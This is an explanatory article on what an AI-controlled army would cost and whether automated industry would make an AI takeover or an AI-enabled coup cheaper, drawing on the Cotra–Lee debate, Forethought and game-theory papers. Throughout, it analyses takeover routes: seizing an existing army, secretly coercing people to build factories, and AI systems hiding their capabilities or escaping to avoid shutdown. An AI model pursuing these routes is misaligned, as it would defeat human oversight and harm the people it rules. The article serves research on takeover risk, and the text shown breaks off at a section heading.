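# The cost of AI-controlled armies and whether physical automation would make an AI takeover cheaper

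## What an AI-controlled army is and what its cost includes

An AI-controlled army is a force of armed machines, with few or no human soldiers, in which AI systems direct movement and the use of weapons. The idea comes up in debates about AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over a country or the world against the wishes of its people, and about AI-enabled coups, in which a small group of people seizes power using AI in place of human supporters. Either would probably need force, or a believable threat of it, at some point, and machines that can fight, guard and repair require money, factories and time.

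Writers disagree about how much protection that expense gives. Some think the price of the machines and the time needed to build factories would delay any takeover. Others expect physical automation, the replacement of human manual work by AI-directed machines, to remove the expense, since robots could then build robots. A third group points out that an AI would not have to pay for an army it seized from someone else. Which view is right depends on four questions: what the machines cost now, how many a takeover would need, how fast production could grow and prices fall, and whether cheap machines help an attacker more than a defender.

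### Remote control and autonomy

An AI-controlled army is one whose weapons are directed by AI rather than by human operators, so armed drones flown by remote pilots don't count. According to Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, older autonomous weapons either had a remote operator or acted alone only within a very narrow scope. The Israeli Harpy, for example, circles over an area looking for radar transmitters, dives into one if it finds it, and can fly home if it doesn't. Newer designs reduce or remove the human role in a much wider range of decisions. The boundary is blurry in practice because, according to the same paper, "human-in-the-loop" once implied hands-on steering but increasingly means that a person presses a button with little insight into what the weapon is doing or why.

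A force's cost is best judged by how many people it needs. An army with one pilot per drone has to recruit, pay and trust as many people as it has drones. The Pentagon wants one operator to direct several machines at once, according to Fox News' *Pentagon jumps from $225M to $55B on drones*, but coordinating many machines fully autonomously is still technically difficult, particularly where an enemy can disrupt communications.

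Human soldiers also have drawbacks that don't appear in a budget. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that a country that starts a war with machines loses fewer of its own people and so faces less political backlash. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that, within a country, even dictators depend on soldiers, who sometimes refuse illegal orders, while machines loyal to one person would not refuse. A machine army could therefore cost more than a human one and still be the better choice for someone whom human soldiers would not follow.

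### Three buyers

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates misuse, where people deliberately use AI for harm, from misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals that conflict with what people intended. An army's buyer could be a state or a small group of plotters, both of which are people using AI, or it could be an AI acting for itself. The same price means something different to each of these three buyers.

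A state can tax, borrow and buy openly. Its spending is constrained by other uses for the money and by whether its legislature agrees. The Pentagon's budget proposal for fiscal year 2027 includes $53.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the office that oversees its drones and other unmanned systems, up from $225.9 million the year before, according to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*. The request covers procurement, operations, maintenance, training and sustainment, and the office would have up to five years to spend the money. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech on 30 September 2026, as Vincent reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Two weeks later he was seeking $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems through reconciliation, a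 procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority, as Oliverio reported in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026).

Plotters must also hide the force while they build it. Forethought calls building a significant force today "slow and visible", because it takes many people a long time and somebody would notice and stop it. Forethought describes two ways around this. A head of state or senior officer could abuse procurement to build a personal guard. Taxpayers would pay for it, and the plotters would need only a respectable reason for the order. Or the head of a dominant AI company could build factories and general-purpose robots for ordinary business and convert them later, though this assumes AI far beyond today's. The plotters might not need many machines, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions where the plotters kept other forces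 from intervening.

An AI acting for itself has no treasury and no legal standing to buy anything. It would have to earn money through people or firms, steal it, or persuade somebody to order the machines on its behalf, all of which leave traces. It may also need to buy much more than an army. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Lee debate when AI systems could become self-sufficient. Cotra defines this as having the factories, mines, chip plants and robots to keep growing their own population without human labour. She guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people. An AI that meant to do without those people would have to pay for all that industry, while one content to rule over them and keep them at work would not.

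### The formula and a worked example

The direct cost of a force over a number of years has four terms:

Cost = (N × h) + (T × N × r) + (T × L × h) + F

N is the number of machines, and h is the hardware cost of each. T is the number of years, and r is the yearly cost of maintenance, energy and control compute for one machine. Control compute is the computing that directs the machine, whether on board or in a data centre. L is the number of machines lost each year, and F is the cost of any new factories.

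This example uses an army of 1,000 machines, about as many as the soldiers in a large battalion, at $35,000 each. The annual maintenance cost, a third of the purchase price, comes from Todd (2025), *How quickly could robots scale up?*, as do the table's figures for electricity and computing. The loss rate of one in five is arbitrary.

| Item, for 1,000 machines | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
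| Purchase | $35,000 each | $35 million, once |
| Maintenance | one third of purchase price a year | $11.7 million a year |
| Electricity | 0.3 kilowatts, day and night, at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour | $0.26 million a year |
| Control compute | $10 per machine per hour, day and night | $88 million a year |
| Losses | 200 machines a year | $7 million a year |

Purchase and maintenance alone cost $46.7 million in the first year and $70 million over three years. Todd assumes that a robot working around the clock lasts three years, so a buyer who wanted the force for six years would have to buy it twice. Purchase and maintenance would then total $140 million, even without any fighting.

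The $35,000 figure is low because it covers only the materials in a humanoid, a robot with two legs and two arms. It is the Bank of America Institute's number for 2025, as reported by Fortune (2026), and it excludes assembly, the maker's profit, and the weapons and armour an army would need. eWeek's *How Much Does a Humanoid Robot Cost?* warns against confusing manufacturing cost with selling price, because buyers also pay for onboard computers, software, model training and support. Todd put the cost of a humanoid at about $100,000 in early 2025. At that price, the purchase cost rises to $100 million and maintenance to $33 million a year.

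Control compute is the largest line in the table and also the least certain. Todd reached $10 an hour by assuming that a robot handles 180,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) an hour, at the price of what was then OpenAI's most expensive model. He also assumed that algorithms become three times more efficient each year, which would cut the cost to just under $10 million after two years and make it negligible after six. Many weapons don't need this kind of compute. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that the Russian Lancet, a drone that tracks its target and crashes into it, runs on a small Nvidia module inside the airframe. A cheap module can follow a vehicle, but searching a building or repairing another robot is harder. If the computing happens in a distant data centre, the army also needs a radio link that its enemy cannot jam.

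Todd's maintenance figure is an assumption too. He took the 10% of capital cost that a car owner might spend each year and raised it because robots are more complex. General Robots, a robotics newsletter, instead added up the costs of servicing a robot every six months. Each visit costs about $1,000 in shipping and technicians' time, plus another $1,000 for the week of work the robot misses, for a total of $4,000 a year. An army has no revenue to lose, so its cash cost would be $2,000 a year per machine, far below Todd's third. But each machine would still be away for two weeks a year, so the army would need about 1,040 machines to keep 1,000 on duty.

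Both estimates assume that the robots are fairly reliable and do civilian work. Timothy B. Lee, the sceptic in his debate with Cotra, imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor wears down. At $1,000 a visit, repairs would cost $52,000 a year, more than the robot's purchase price.

Losses depend on what the force is for. A force guarding a quiet capital might lose almost nothing. An FPV drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers through its onboard camera, is often used only once, as a guided explosive. For drones used this way, buying and replacing them are the same expense, and the relevant figure is how many the owner can get each month. Armies call a machine attritable when it is cheap enough that they can accept losing it in use.

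The last term, new factories, is zero for 1,000 humanoids. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16,000 in 2025, so the order would be about 6% of that year's output. Agility's RoboFab plant, which makes 150 to 500 a year, would need two to nearly seven years to fill the order alone, although the company's target is 10,000 a year. The term grows quickly with the number of robots needed. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 workers to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

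### Delay and discovery

The formula covers only money, so it leaves out the wait before delivery and the risk of discovery, which grows with the wait. Building a new robot factory takes six to nine months in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries, according to Denain and Rivière, though refitting an existing car plant can take as little as six to ten months. If a hidden programme had a 5% chance of discovery each month, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would have a 66% chance of still being secret after eight months (0.95 to the power of 8) and a 29% chance after two years.

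A state that has announced its programme can ignore that sum, though its rivals will use the two years to arm. For plotters, or for an AI acting alone, the two years may matter more than the $35 million, so it might make sense for them to pay well over the market price for machines that already exist.

### The learning curve

Prices do not stay put. In many industries the cost of a unit falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number ever made, doubles. Engineers call this a learning curve, or Wright's law:

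Cost after k doublings = starting cost × (1 − p)^k

Here p is the fall in cost per doubling. Todd uses 20%, the rate he gives for solar energy. After ten doublings, the cost is 0.8^10, or about 11%, of its starting level, so the $35,000 machine would cost about $3,800. Starting from at least the 16,000 humanoids of 2025, ten doublings (a 1,024-fold increase) would mean more than 16 million machines.

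The machine's cost depends heavily on p. Todd mentions estimates from 5% to 40% for other industries. After the same ten doublings, the machine would cost about $21,000 at a 5% rate and about $210 at a 40% rate.

A small buyer can barely lower the price of humanoids through its own orders. An order for 1,000 adds at most a sixteenth to the number ever made, which would lower the unit cost by less than 2% if that cost falls 20% each time cumulative production doubles. The buyer has to wait for warehouses, car makers and governments to bring the price down, and then it pays the same price they do.

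The curve also leaves out some costs. In his exchange with Cotra, Lee accepts that unit cost falls very predictably once manufacturing has begun to scale, but he has doubts about energy efficiency, reliability and repair. He notes that the sidewalk delivery robots he saw at George Mason University six years earlier worked well then but are still not everywhere, and he suspects that repairs, human upkeep and thin margins held them back. Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware. If she is right, better software could make existing machines much more useful without any new factory, and the cost of a capable force could drop faster than the price of its hardware.

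### Absolute and relative cost

Everything so far concerns absolute cost, which is what a force costs its owner. Relative cost compares that with the cost of the opposing force, and a force can be expensive by one measure and cheap by the other. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Task & Purpose about $100,000 drones destroying radars worth several million dollars. That price is high for a drone but low compared with the radar it destroys. Fox News reports that defence officials describe firing expensive interceptors at far cheaper drones as a "math problem".

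Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that uncrewed aircraft might cost 10 to 100 times less than the crewed ones they replace. This compares a new weapon with an old one, and the opponent can buy the new one too. If the learning curve cuts the price of robots by 90% for everyone, many more people could afford a coup group's 1,000 machines, but the group would be no stronger against a government that spends as much as before and gets ten times as many. The Pentagon's request for 2027 is already about 1,500 times the $35 million in the example. However, the plotters need a favourable ratio only against the units that can reach the capital in time, which may be a small part of what the state owns.

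## The case that expense and slow manufacturing delay a takeover

The argument for delay has four steps:

1. Lasting control over a country or the world takes physical force. It also takes upkeep of whatever the ruler relies on, such as weapons, power stations and computers.
2. Machines that could do this work in place of people are expensive and unreliable.
3. Building enough of them takes years of industrial work that other people can see.
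4. So an AI that wants to rule has to wait, bargain with people or depend on them until machines can do the physical work.

Much of the support for these steps comes from the debate between Cotra and Lee in the magazine Asterisk. Lee reports on AI and robotics, and Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Their forecasts are about self-sufficient AI, which is a more demanding goal than an army, and not about a takeover. They are still relevant because the robots and skills that would let an AI do without human labour could also build and repair an army.

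### Force and upkeep

The claim about force and upkeep holds only if an AI could not secure lasting control through persuasion, hacking or legal authority alone. It also assumes that the AI cares about the future. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that an AI without long-term goals might not mind dooming itself, though it would also have less reason to seize power.

An AI could kill a great many people without an army, for example by releasing a pathogen, but it would still need a way to keep itself running. RAND, an American research organisation, studied how an AI might cause human extinction. According to The Sociable, RAND listed four requirements: the aim of causing extinction, access to the computer systems that run physical equipment, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers.

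In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) describes the work robots would have to do if everyone died. They would have to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. For a while, the AI systems could run more copies of themselves by making their software more efficient. After that, to keep growing, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power plants. Over longer periods, they would also have to deal with scarce materials, pollution and geomagnetic storms.

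A takeover that wrecked human supply chains would therefore cut off the AI's supply of chips and robots. GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models, last about five to seven years, according to AI Impacts. Replacements come from one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, with only a few firms at each step, spread across many countries. If chips last six years and those in use range evenly from new to worn out, half of them would wear out within three years after production stopped. Electricity would probably fail much sooner, because people run the power plants and make the spare parts.

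An AI might get around this by scavenging. With a few working robots, it could collect chips from homes and data centres, run them on solar panels and build replacement robots from salvaged parts. It would then have years to develop a way of making chips that is simpler and slower than any firm would pay for. This is more plausible for an AI that can run on a handful of chips than for one that fills a data centre, and it requires robots that can already repair each other. A commenter on the AI Impacts essay complains that it overlooks partial solutions like this. The commenter accepts that an AI would need people for some time and thinks the interesting question is how long.

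A related objection is that the AI could practise every necessary skill before it attacked. AI Impacts replies that it could, but that people would notice an AI running a chip plant or its own electric grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. An AI that skipped the practice would be risking its future on skills it had never tried.

The logistics argument applies only to takeovers that kill the workers or break up trade. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while people still did key physical tasks. Needing people for upkeep would then give the AI systems a reason to keep them alive and working, which would protect people much less than a reason not to take over.

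### Reliability and repair

The claim that machines are too costly and unreliable holds only if robots are expensive and also so bad at the work, or so hard to keep running, that an AI could not compensate by using more of them.

Lee's main example is the slow spread of Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which are simple boxes on wheels. He doesn't think they needed any major hardware breakthrough, and he admits he can't say exactly why they are still far from common. This makes the example suggestive but hard to apply to an army. If thin profit margins are part of why the robots have spread slowly, they would not hold back an AI that wanted soldiers, since soldiers don't have to make a profit.

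A humanoid robot is harder to build than a simple wheeled one. Lee describes a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repair after a few days, whereas a human body can work for 10 to 30 years. He is particularly doubtful about hands. Robots can dance fairly easily, but picking up an object without crushing it takes the right amount of force, which people judge using the many touch sensors in their hands. Skin also heals when cut, unlike steel and plastic. Lee compares the problem to building a bird. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, but nobody knows how to build one that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch.

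Cotra replies that the main obstacle is weak software, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars, and that an AI with better software might have thousands of existing robot bodies to use. She concedes that the bodies may also fall short, and says roboticists disagree about this. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, raises the possibility that robots could make up for a poor sense of touch with other sensors, much as self-driving cars use lidar, which measures distance with lasers, to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes. Lee partly agrees, saying that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs, though people might have to fit the world's machines with bigger knobs.

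Robots' lack of dexterity would hinder maintenance more than fighting. A flying drone has no hands, and a robot guarding a gate doesn't need good ones. But replacing a motor inside another robot takes the fine manipulation that Lee thinks robots lack. An AI might therefore have robots that can win a battle years before it has robots that can maintain its army.

Frequent breakdowns matter less if robots can do the repairs. Suppose a robot works for *m* hours between breakdowns and each repair takes another robot *w* hours:

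Share of the fleet's working time spent on repairs = w / m

Lee's robot with the weak elbow motor breaks down once a week, so if it works day and night, m, its working time between breakdowns, is 168 hours. If the robots repaired each other and each repair took 20 hours, repairs would take up a manageable 12% of the fleet's time. If each repair took 168 hours, the robots would have no time for anything else. The formula also holds only if there is a supply of new elbow motors, so the army would still need a factory somewhere. Lee concedes that an AI that needed only 1,000 humanoid bodies could get by with ones that broke down every week, because it could keep repairing or replacing them. His argument depends on an AI needing many millions.

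### Years of visible building

The claim about building time holds only if production grows slowly even when many people want it to grow fast, and if somebody who sees the factories recognises the danger and can stop them.

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with all the abilities of a human body to between 100 million and a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. Even that timeline implies rapid growth. Going from the roughly 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 to 100 million takes between 12 and 13 doublings, which means one every nine or ten months over 10 years, or one every 19 months over 20 years. Cotra's example of a trend worth extrapolating, production that doubles every year, falls within that range. So they disagree less about how fast production could grow than about when the growth starts. Lee doesn't count today's humanoids as working prototypes,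 while Cotra thinks they may only need better software.

The start is also the hardest part to predict. Lee says Waymo's self-driving software already handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, but nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99%. The company now has working cars but will still need years to put them in most cities, because it has to build factories and get approval from regulators.

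Learning to run factories may take as long as building them. Lee thinks that if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. He argues that thousands of people in Taiwan know things nobody has written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this work because automating it is profitable, and that AI systems may become such good learners that they can read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

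Lee questions how profitable it would be to automate chip plants. Replacing workers would save their salaries, but he isn't sure it would make a plant run much faster, and he suspects that most routine tasks there are already automated. Cotra answers that the gain would come from building more plants. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply, and Collier adds that attempts to make chips in America keep running into a shortage of trained people. Lee agrees that more plants would be profitable. But robots alone won't fix the shortage if what's missing is expertise that people struggle to pass on even to each other.

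Profit is a weaker motive for automation further up the supply chain, where thousands of firms make parts and materials that few people think about. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle these jobs, just as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time. Lee expects specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of a job and a person to do the rest, so a mine in Chile, for example, would still need someone on site. He thinks such jobs would employ far more than a few thousand people worldwide, which would leave an AI dependent on human workers long after most physical work was automated.

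Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, makes a military version of the argument in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Weapons development starts with battlefield observations and moves through research, design, testing and mass production. Human expertise is now the scarcest input at every stage. If AI made expertise abundant, he argues, laboratories, test ranges, production lines and combat data would become the limit. An AI could design an aircraft quickly and still have to wait for a wind tunnel and an assembly line. Feedback takes time as well. Pilots of the P-51 Mustang, a Second World War fighter, had to report its poor range and performance at altitude before engineers gave it the engine that made it a success.

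Lavelle, who is advising states on how to compete, wants America to build the capacity to make drones, ground robots and uncrewed ships now, even though their software is imperfect, so that the hardware is ready when the software improves. This would shorten the delay, because anyone who later gained control of those factories would have less left to build.

The visibility of robot factories offers less protection against a takeover than it seems to, because a factory looks much the same whatever its owner intends. Forethought suggests that plotters could build one as an ordinary business. Cotra notes that an AI could also manipulate or coerce people into building what it needs, perhaps in secret.

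These disagreements lead to very different dates. Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance of never happening, with a median of 50 years. He calls this a strong intuition from years of writing about robots. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. She doubts that regulation, workplace culture and physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI systems had the necessary skills. She expects that earlier systems will have automated much of the industry by then, and that AI companies can buy or build the parts of the supply chain that lag behind.

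In another post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the process into three stages. At *adequacy*, machines can barely keep a sector going without people. At *parity*, removing the AI systems would slow the sector more than removing the people would. At *supremacy*, output would rise if the people left. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within the next couple of years, parity a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. After that, she thinks, AI hardware production would mainly depend on deploying AI in enough places and making enough actuators, the parts that let software move physical things. Even on her fast timeline, then, the last obstacle is manufacturing, which Lee expects to take a decade or two.

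### Waiting, depending and bargaining

An AI that still needed human workers might rule through them. Cotra and Lee both imagine people wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI directs their manual work. Lee thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hopes people would refuse. He estimates that the AI would need tens of millions of workers. Cotra thinks robots might do nearly all the physical work, with only thousands of people doing the rest. An AI that needed only a few thousand people could coerce them or find willing defectors, which would be much harder with tens of millions.

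Bargaining is the more hopeful response to high costs. The philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a standard model of war in which two sides dispute a pot of resources worth 1. The AI wins a war with probability p, and the fighting destroys a fraction d of the pot:

AI's expected value from war = p × (1 − d)

People's expected value from war = (1 − p) × (1 − d)

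If each side has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of the resources at stake, each can expect to end up with 40% of the original total by fighting. Any peaceful split that gives the AI between 40% and 60% is better for both. The price of an army makes war less attractive to the AI in particular. If it had to spend another 10% of the total on machines, its expected share from war would drop to 30%, and it should accept a smaller share in a peaceful split.

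Goldstein doubts that this would keep the peace, because the two sides may disagree about who would win. Suppose war would destroy 20% of a pot worth 1, and each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning. Each then expects 0.56 from war, and no split of the pot can give both that much. A more destructive war leaves more room for such errors. If fighting destroyed 40% of the pot, each side would expect 0.42, and a deal would be possible again. But people have no past wars with AI to learn from, and they find AI abilities hard to measure.

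An AI that waits for robots to become cheaper grows stronger in the meantime. People who expect that have a reason to attack early, and an AI that expects them to attack has a reason to strike first. High costs can therefore delay a takeover while making the stand-off more dangerous. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a game in which people either trust the AI or try to shut it down. In this game, conflict is the only equilibrium whenever the AI's net incentive to seize control is zero or more, so the cost of an army prevents conflict only if it makes that incentive negative.

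Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the cost of conflict is not enough to prevent it under current law. If a company's AI has some unwanted goals, the company would rather replace it with one that does more of what the company wants. An AI that expects this has a reason to resist. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. The payoffs below are invented to show the structure, with the AI's payoff first and people's second.

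| | People leave the AI running | People try to shut it down |
|---|---|---|
| AI stays peaceful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| AI attacks | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose an attack requires an army that costs the AI 2 points. Attacking then brings it 2 instead of 4 if people leave it running, and −1 instead of 1 if they don't. Staying peaceful is now better for the AI in both cases. But people still get 4 from shutting down a peaceful AI and only 3 from leaving it alone, so they shut it down. The prospect of shutdown gives the AI a strong reason to hide, escape or find somebody else's army, even though it has no reason to attack with an army it must pay for.

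Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue, so that they and people can trade. A contract not to destroy each other would be worthless, since a breach might leave nobody to sue. Many small deals could work, because each leaves both sides better off and a war would end them. If trade adds 2 points to each side's payoff from peace, people get 5 by leaving the AI running and 4 by shutting it down. Peace is then the better choice for people, as it already was for the AI because of the expense of attacking.

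This argument applies only to AI of moderate power, which has some chance of escaping human control but would run a real risk in an all-out conflict. A much stronger AI might not need people or have any reason to fear them. Expensive machines may keep an AI in the moderate range for longer, but falling costs would eventually move it beyond that range.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, works out when people would lose their bargaining power. In his model, an AI that doesn't care about people will accept a deal that leaves them better off than before AI only if:

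(1 − θ) + γ > x

Here θ is the AI's independence, from 0 (fully dependent on people) to 1 (fully independent). γ is the loss people can impose on the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of what it can produce, and x is the share of resources people need to be as well off as before AI. Suppose x is 0.3 and γ is 0.1. At 70% independence, the left side is 0.4, so a deal is possible. At full independence, it is 0.1, and the AI gains more by refusing. Physical automation raises θ. γ also falls as the AI becomes able to produce more, unless the loss people can impose grows as fast.

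Even before then, people the AI needs may still get poor terms. Mohseni shows that if the AI can get the same input from several groups of people, they undercut each other until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. Tens of millions of workers may therefore have little bargaining power unless they act together. The few firms that can make advanced chips have much more bargaining power, but everyone else then depends on how those firms use it.

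Mohseni also finds that an AI's promise is most likely to last if the AI binds itself while people can still stop it. Yet people may not know when they are about to lose that ability. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and if such systems are fairly rare and can easily hide their abilities, then every highly capable AI gains by appearing weaker, including one that shares human goals. An AI waiting for cheaper robots could therefore look like one that has no use for them.

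*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) gives a different reason why even an AI that is stronger than people and wants what they have might show restraint. If people can move between rival AIs, one that takes too much drives them away and loses future income. If they can't leave, a patient AI still has a reason to keep them productive, because it can take less from poor people. This restraint might prevent a massacre but not a takeover, because an AI that keeps people alive so it can go on taking from them already controls them.

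### When an expensive army causes no delay

A high price delays a buyer only while the buyer can't raise the money. If an army costs C, the buyer has B, the price falls by a fraction f each year and the buyer's funds grow by a fraction g, then:

Years of waiting = ln(C / B) / ln((1 + g) / (1 − f))

The materials for the 1,000 humanoids cost $35 million. An AI with a fixed $10 million would wait 5.6 years to afford them if prices fell by 20% a year, and about 2.5 years if they fell by 40%. If prices fell by 20% a year and its money doubled every year, it would wait less than 17 months. The formula leaves out construction time, so the actual wait can't be shorter than the time it takes to deliver the machines.

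If somebody else pays, the wait can be zero, and the delay argument then depends on how well the owner guards its army.

The argument is also weaker if a takeover needs only a small force, because fewer machines mean a lower C. Lee's many millions of robots are meant to replace human labour across an economy. Plotters who want to hold a capital for a week don't have to replace miners or chip engineers, and they can leave repairs to human mechanics. Even at Todd's higher price, many companies and every large state could afford 1,000 humanoids.

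Rapidly falling costs could end the delay even for an AI that had to pay for everything itself. Cotra thinks the AI might skip humanoids by directing laboratory research into tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks the machines could take decades to develop, and Lavelle's point about physical testing would apply to them too.

For ordinary robots, Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch over the next few years. Lee would bring his forecast forward if the number, price and repairability of humanoids improved faster than he expects. If robotics progressed rapidly but there were still few humanoids, that would suggest to him that people will remain essential. Cotra wants repeated, detailed counts of the people, machines and power plants that keep today's AI running. She says that if automation isn't taking over more of that work, she will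 conclude that things are moving more slowly than she thought.

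## The case that automated industry would make an army cheap

Even on Cotra's fast timeline, an AI would have to wait for factories, and the length of the wait depends on whether people or machines build them. A company that doubles its factories today must also find twice as many workers, whom it can't manufacture. Physical automation would remove that limit. If AI-directed machines did all the work of making machines, their owner could turn each year's output into more factories and robots, which would produce still more the next year. This process is called an industrial explosion, and it would change what an army costs relative to everything else its owner could make.

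Suppose an army costs C, and the automated industry behind it produces Y a year and doubles in size every D years. After t years:

Army's cost as a share of one year's output = (C / Y) × 2^(−t / D)

An army that would have taken 10% of a year's output at the start takes about 0.3% after output has doubled five times, even though each machine in it still needs as much steel and as many motors as before. Any fall in unit price from the learning curve would reduce that share further.

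In this argument, the army becomes cheap because its owner has become much richer, so the argument applies to whoever controls the factories. Plotters with $35 million gain nothing from someone else's industrial explosion until prices also fall.

### From directed workers to self-building factories

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a self-described rough research note for Forethought, divides the process into three stages: AI-directed human labour, fully autonomous robot factories, and nanotechnology. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to begin after an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI itself, because physical tasks are more varied than desk work, leave less data to learn from and run into more real-world friction. Growth would also be slower than in the intelligence explosion, because a developer that has trained a powerful AI system can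 run millions of copies at once, while even a perfect humanoid design would take years to reach millions of units.

While robots are still scarce, people would do the manual work under an AI's direction, much as Cotra and Lee imagine. AI would also improve whole factories and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three guesses: a factor of two from making ordinary workers as productive as the best, three from running every firm as well as the top ones, and two from office workers moving into manual jobs after AI takes over their old ones.

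The factor of three looks high. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reports in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry gets roughly 50% more output from the same inputs than an average plant. He expects AI to close only about a third of the gap between strong and weak plants, because the rest reflects pricing, location and measurement error. Doubling the number of manual workers would also help less if they had to share the same machines. A threefold gain would still let existing factories make many more weapons before anyone had a good general-purpose robot, but whoever ordered the weapons would depend on millions of human workers.

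Autonomous factories would take over gradually as robots improved. A large collection of machines, each making parts for others, could make every machine in the collection, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar expect many early robots to be humanoids, because people designed most existing equipment for human bodies, and expect more specialised designs to replace them later.

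Nanotechnology would come last, with tiny machines building a wide range of structures. Smaller things can be quicker to build, much as bacteria multiply faster than large animals. Davidson and Hadshar cite fruit fly populations, which can double in days, as evidence that complex machines might eventually do the same. But an army could be cheap without nanotechnology, since autonomous factories could make ordinary drones and robots.

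### Two estimates of the first doubling

Davidson and Hadshar make two attempts at estimating how quickly autonomous robots could first double in number. One compares the value of the machines and buildings in American manufacturing with the value that manufacturing adds each year:

Doubling time = physical capital ÷ yearly value added = $5.4 trillion ÷ $2.6 trillion ≈ 2.1 years

(The note prints both amounts in billions, which must be a slip, since Binder's series puts the plant and equipment of all private American industry at about $27 trillion. Its summary table also has the fraction upside down.)

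They then adjust this figure in both directions. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the calculation leaves out human labour, which is very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. But robots would cost less than workers and could run a factory day and night, and better management by AI might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They arrive at a doubling time of about a year or less.

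The division is also right only if new machines sit idle until the whole stock has doubled. If each one started work at once, manufacturing capital would grow at 2.6 ÷ 5.4, or 48% a year with continuous compounding, and would double in 1.4 years. If a tenth of it wore out each year, the doubling time would be 1.8 years. A bigger problem is that $5.4 trillion covers only manufacturing. Factories also need power stations, mines and roads, which would eventually have to double as well.

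Their other method asks how long a humanoid robot would take to earn its own price:

Payback time = cost of robot ÷ yearly earnings = $100,000 ÷ $240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or 5 months

Davidson and Hadshar base their estimate of a robot's earnings on an American manual worker's $40,000 a year. They multiply this by three because a robot can work around the clock, and by two because they assume that AI would direct it with the skill of the best workers.

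They think five months is too short for two reasons. First, the $100,000 price includes only a small yearly share of the factory's cost, but rapid growth requires building new factories all the time. If that cost is normally spread over ten years and the number of robots doubles every year, each robot's price has to include about ten times as much of it. Second, a five-month doubling would require building a new factory in weeks, and it now takes a year or two. These corrections raise the estimated doubling time to between one and two years. Free cognitive labour from AI might then halve it, to about a year or less.

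Payback time is weaker evidence than the comparison of capital with output, and Davidson and Hadshar give it less weight. It depends on today's wages, which would fall if millions of robots competed for the same jobs. Also, the $100,000 a robot has earned can buy a second robot only if a factory has the capacity to make it.

Both methods give a doubling time of about a year, but only after large adjustments that the authors chose by judgement. The note is also inconsistent about the real-world doubling time, which is on the order of a year in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix. The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years, so a doubling time of one or two years is ambitious but not absurd.

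After that, Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate. They estimate that robots would double in number between one and five times before technical progress made them twice as easy to build, which would double the growth rate. If the first doubling took a year and the speed doubled after every three doublings, the first nine doublings would take a little over five years (3 + 1.5 + 0.75) and multiply the number of robots by 512. They do not trust this pattern to hold indefinitely. When they extend it until robots use 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth, the doubling time ranges from a few days to less than a second, depending on the learning rate. They say the main weakness is that factories and infrastructure might improve more slowly than robots and hold back growth.

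### How to find the growth rate of an economy that builds itself

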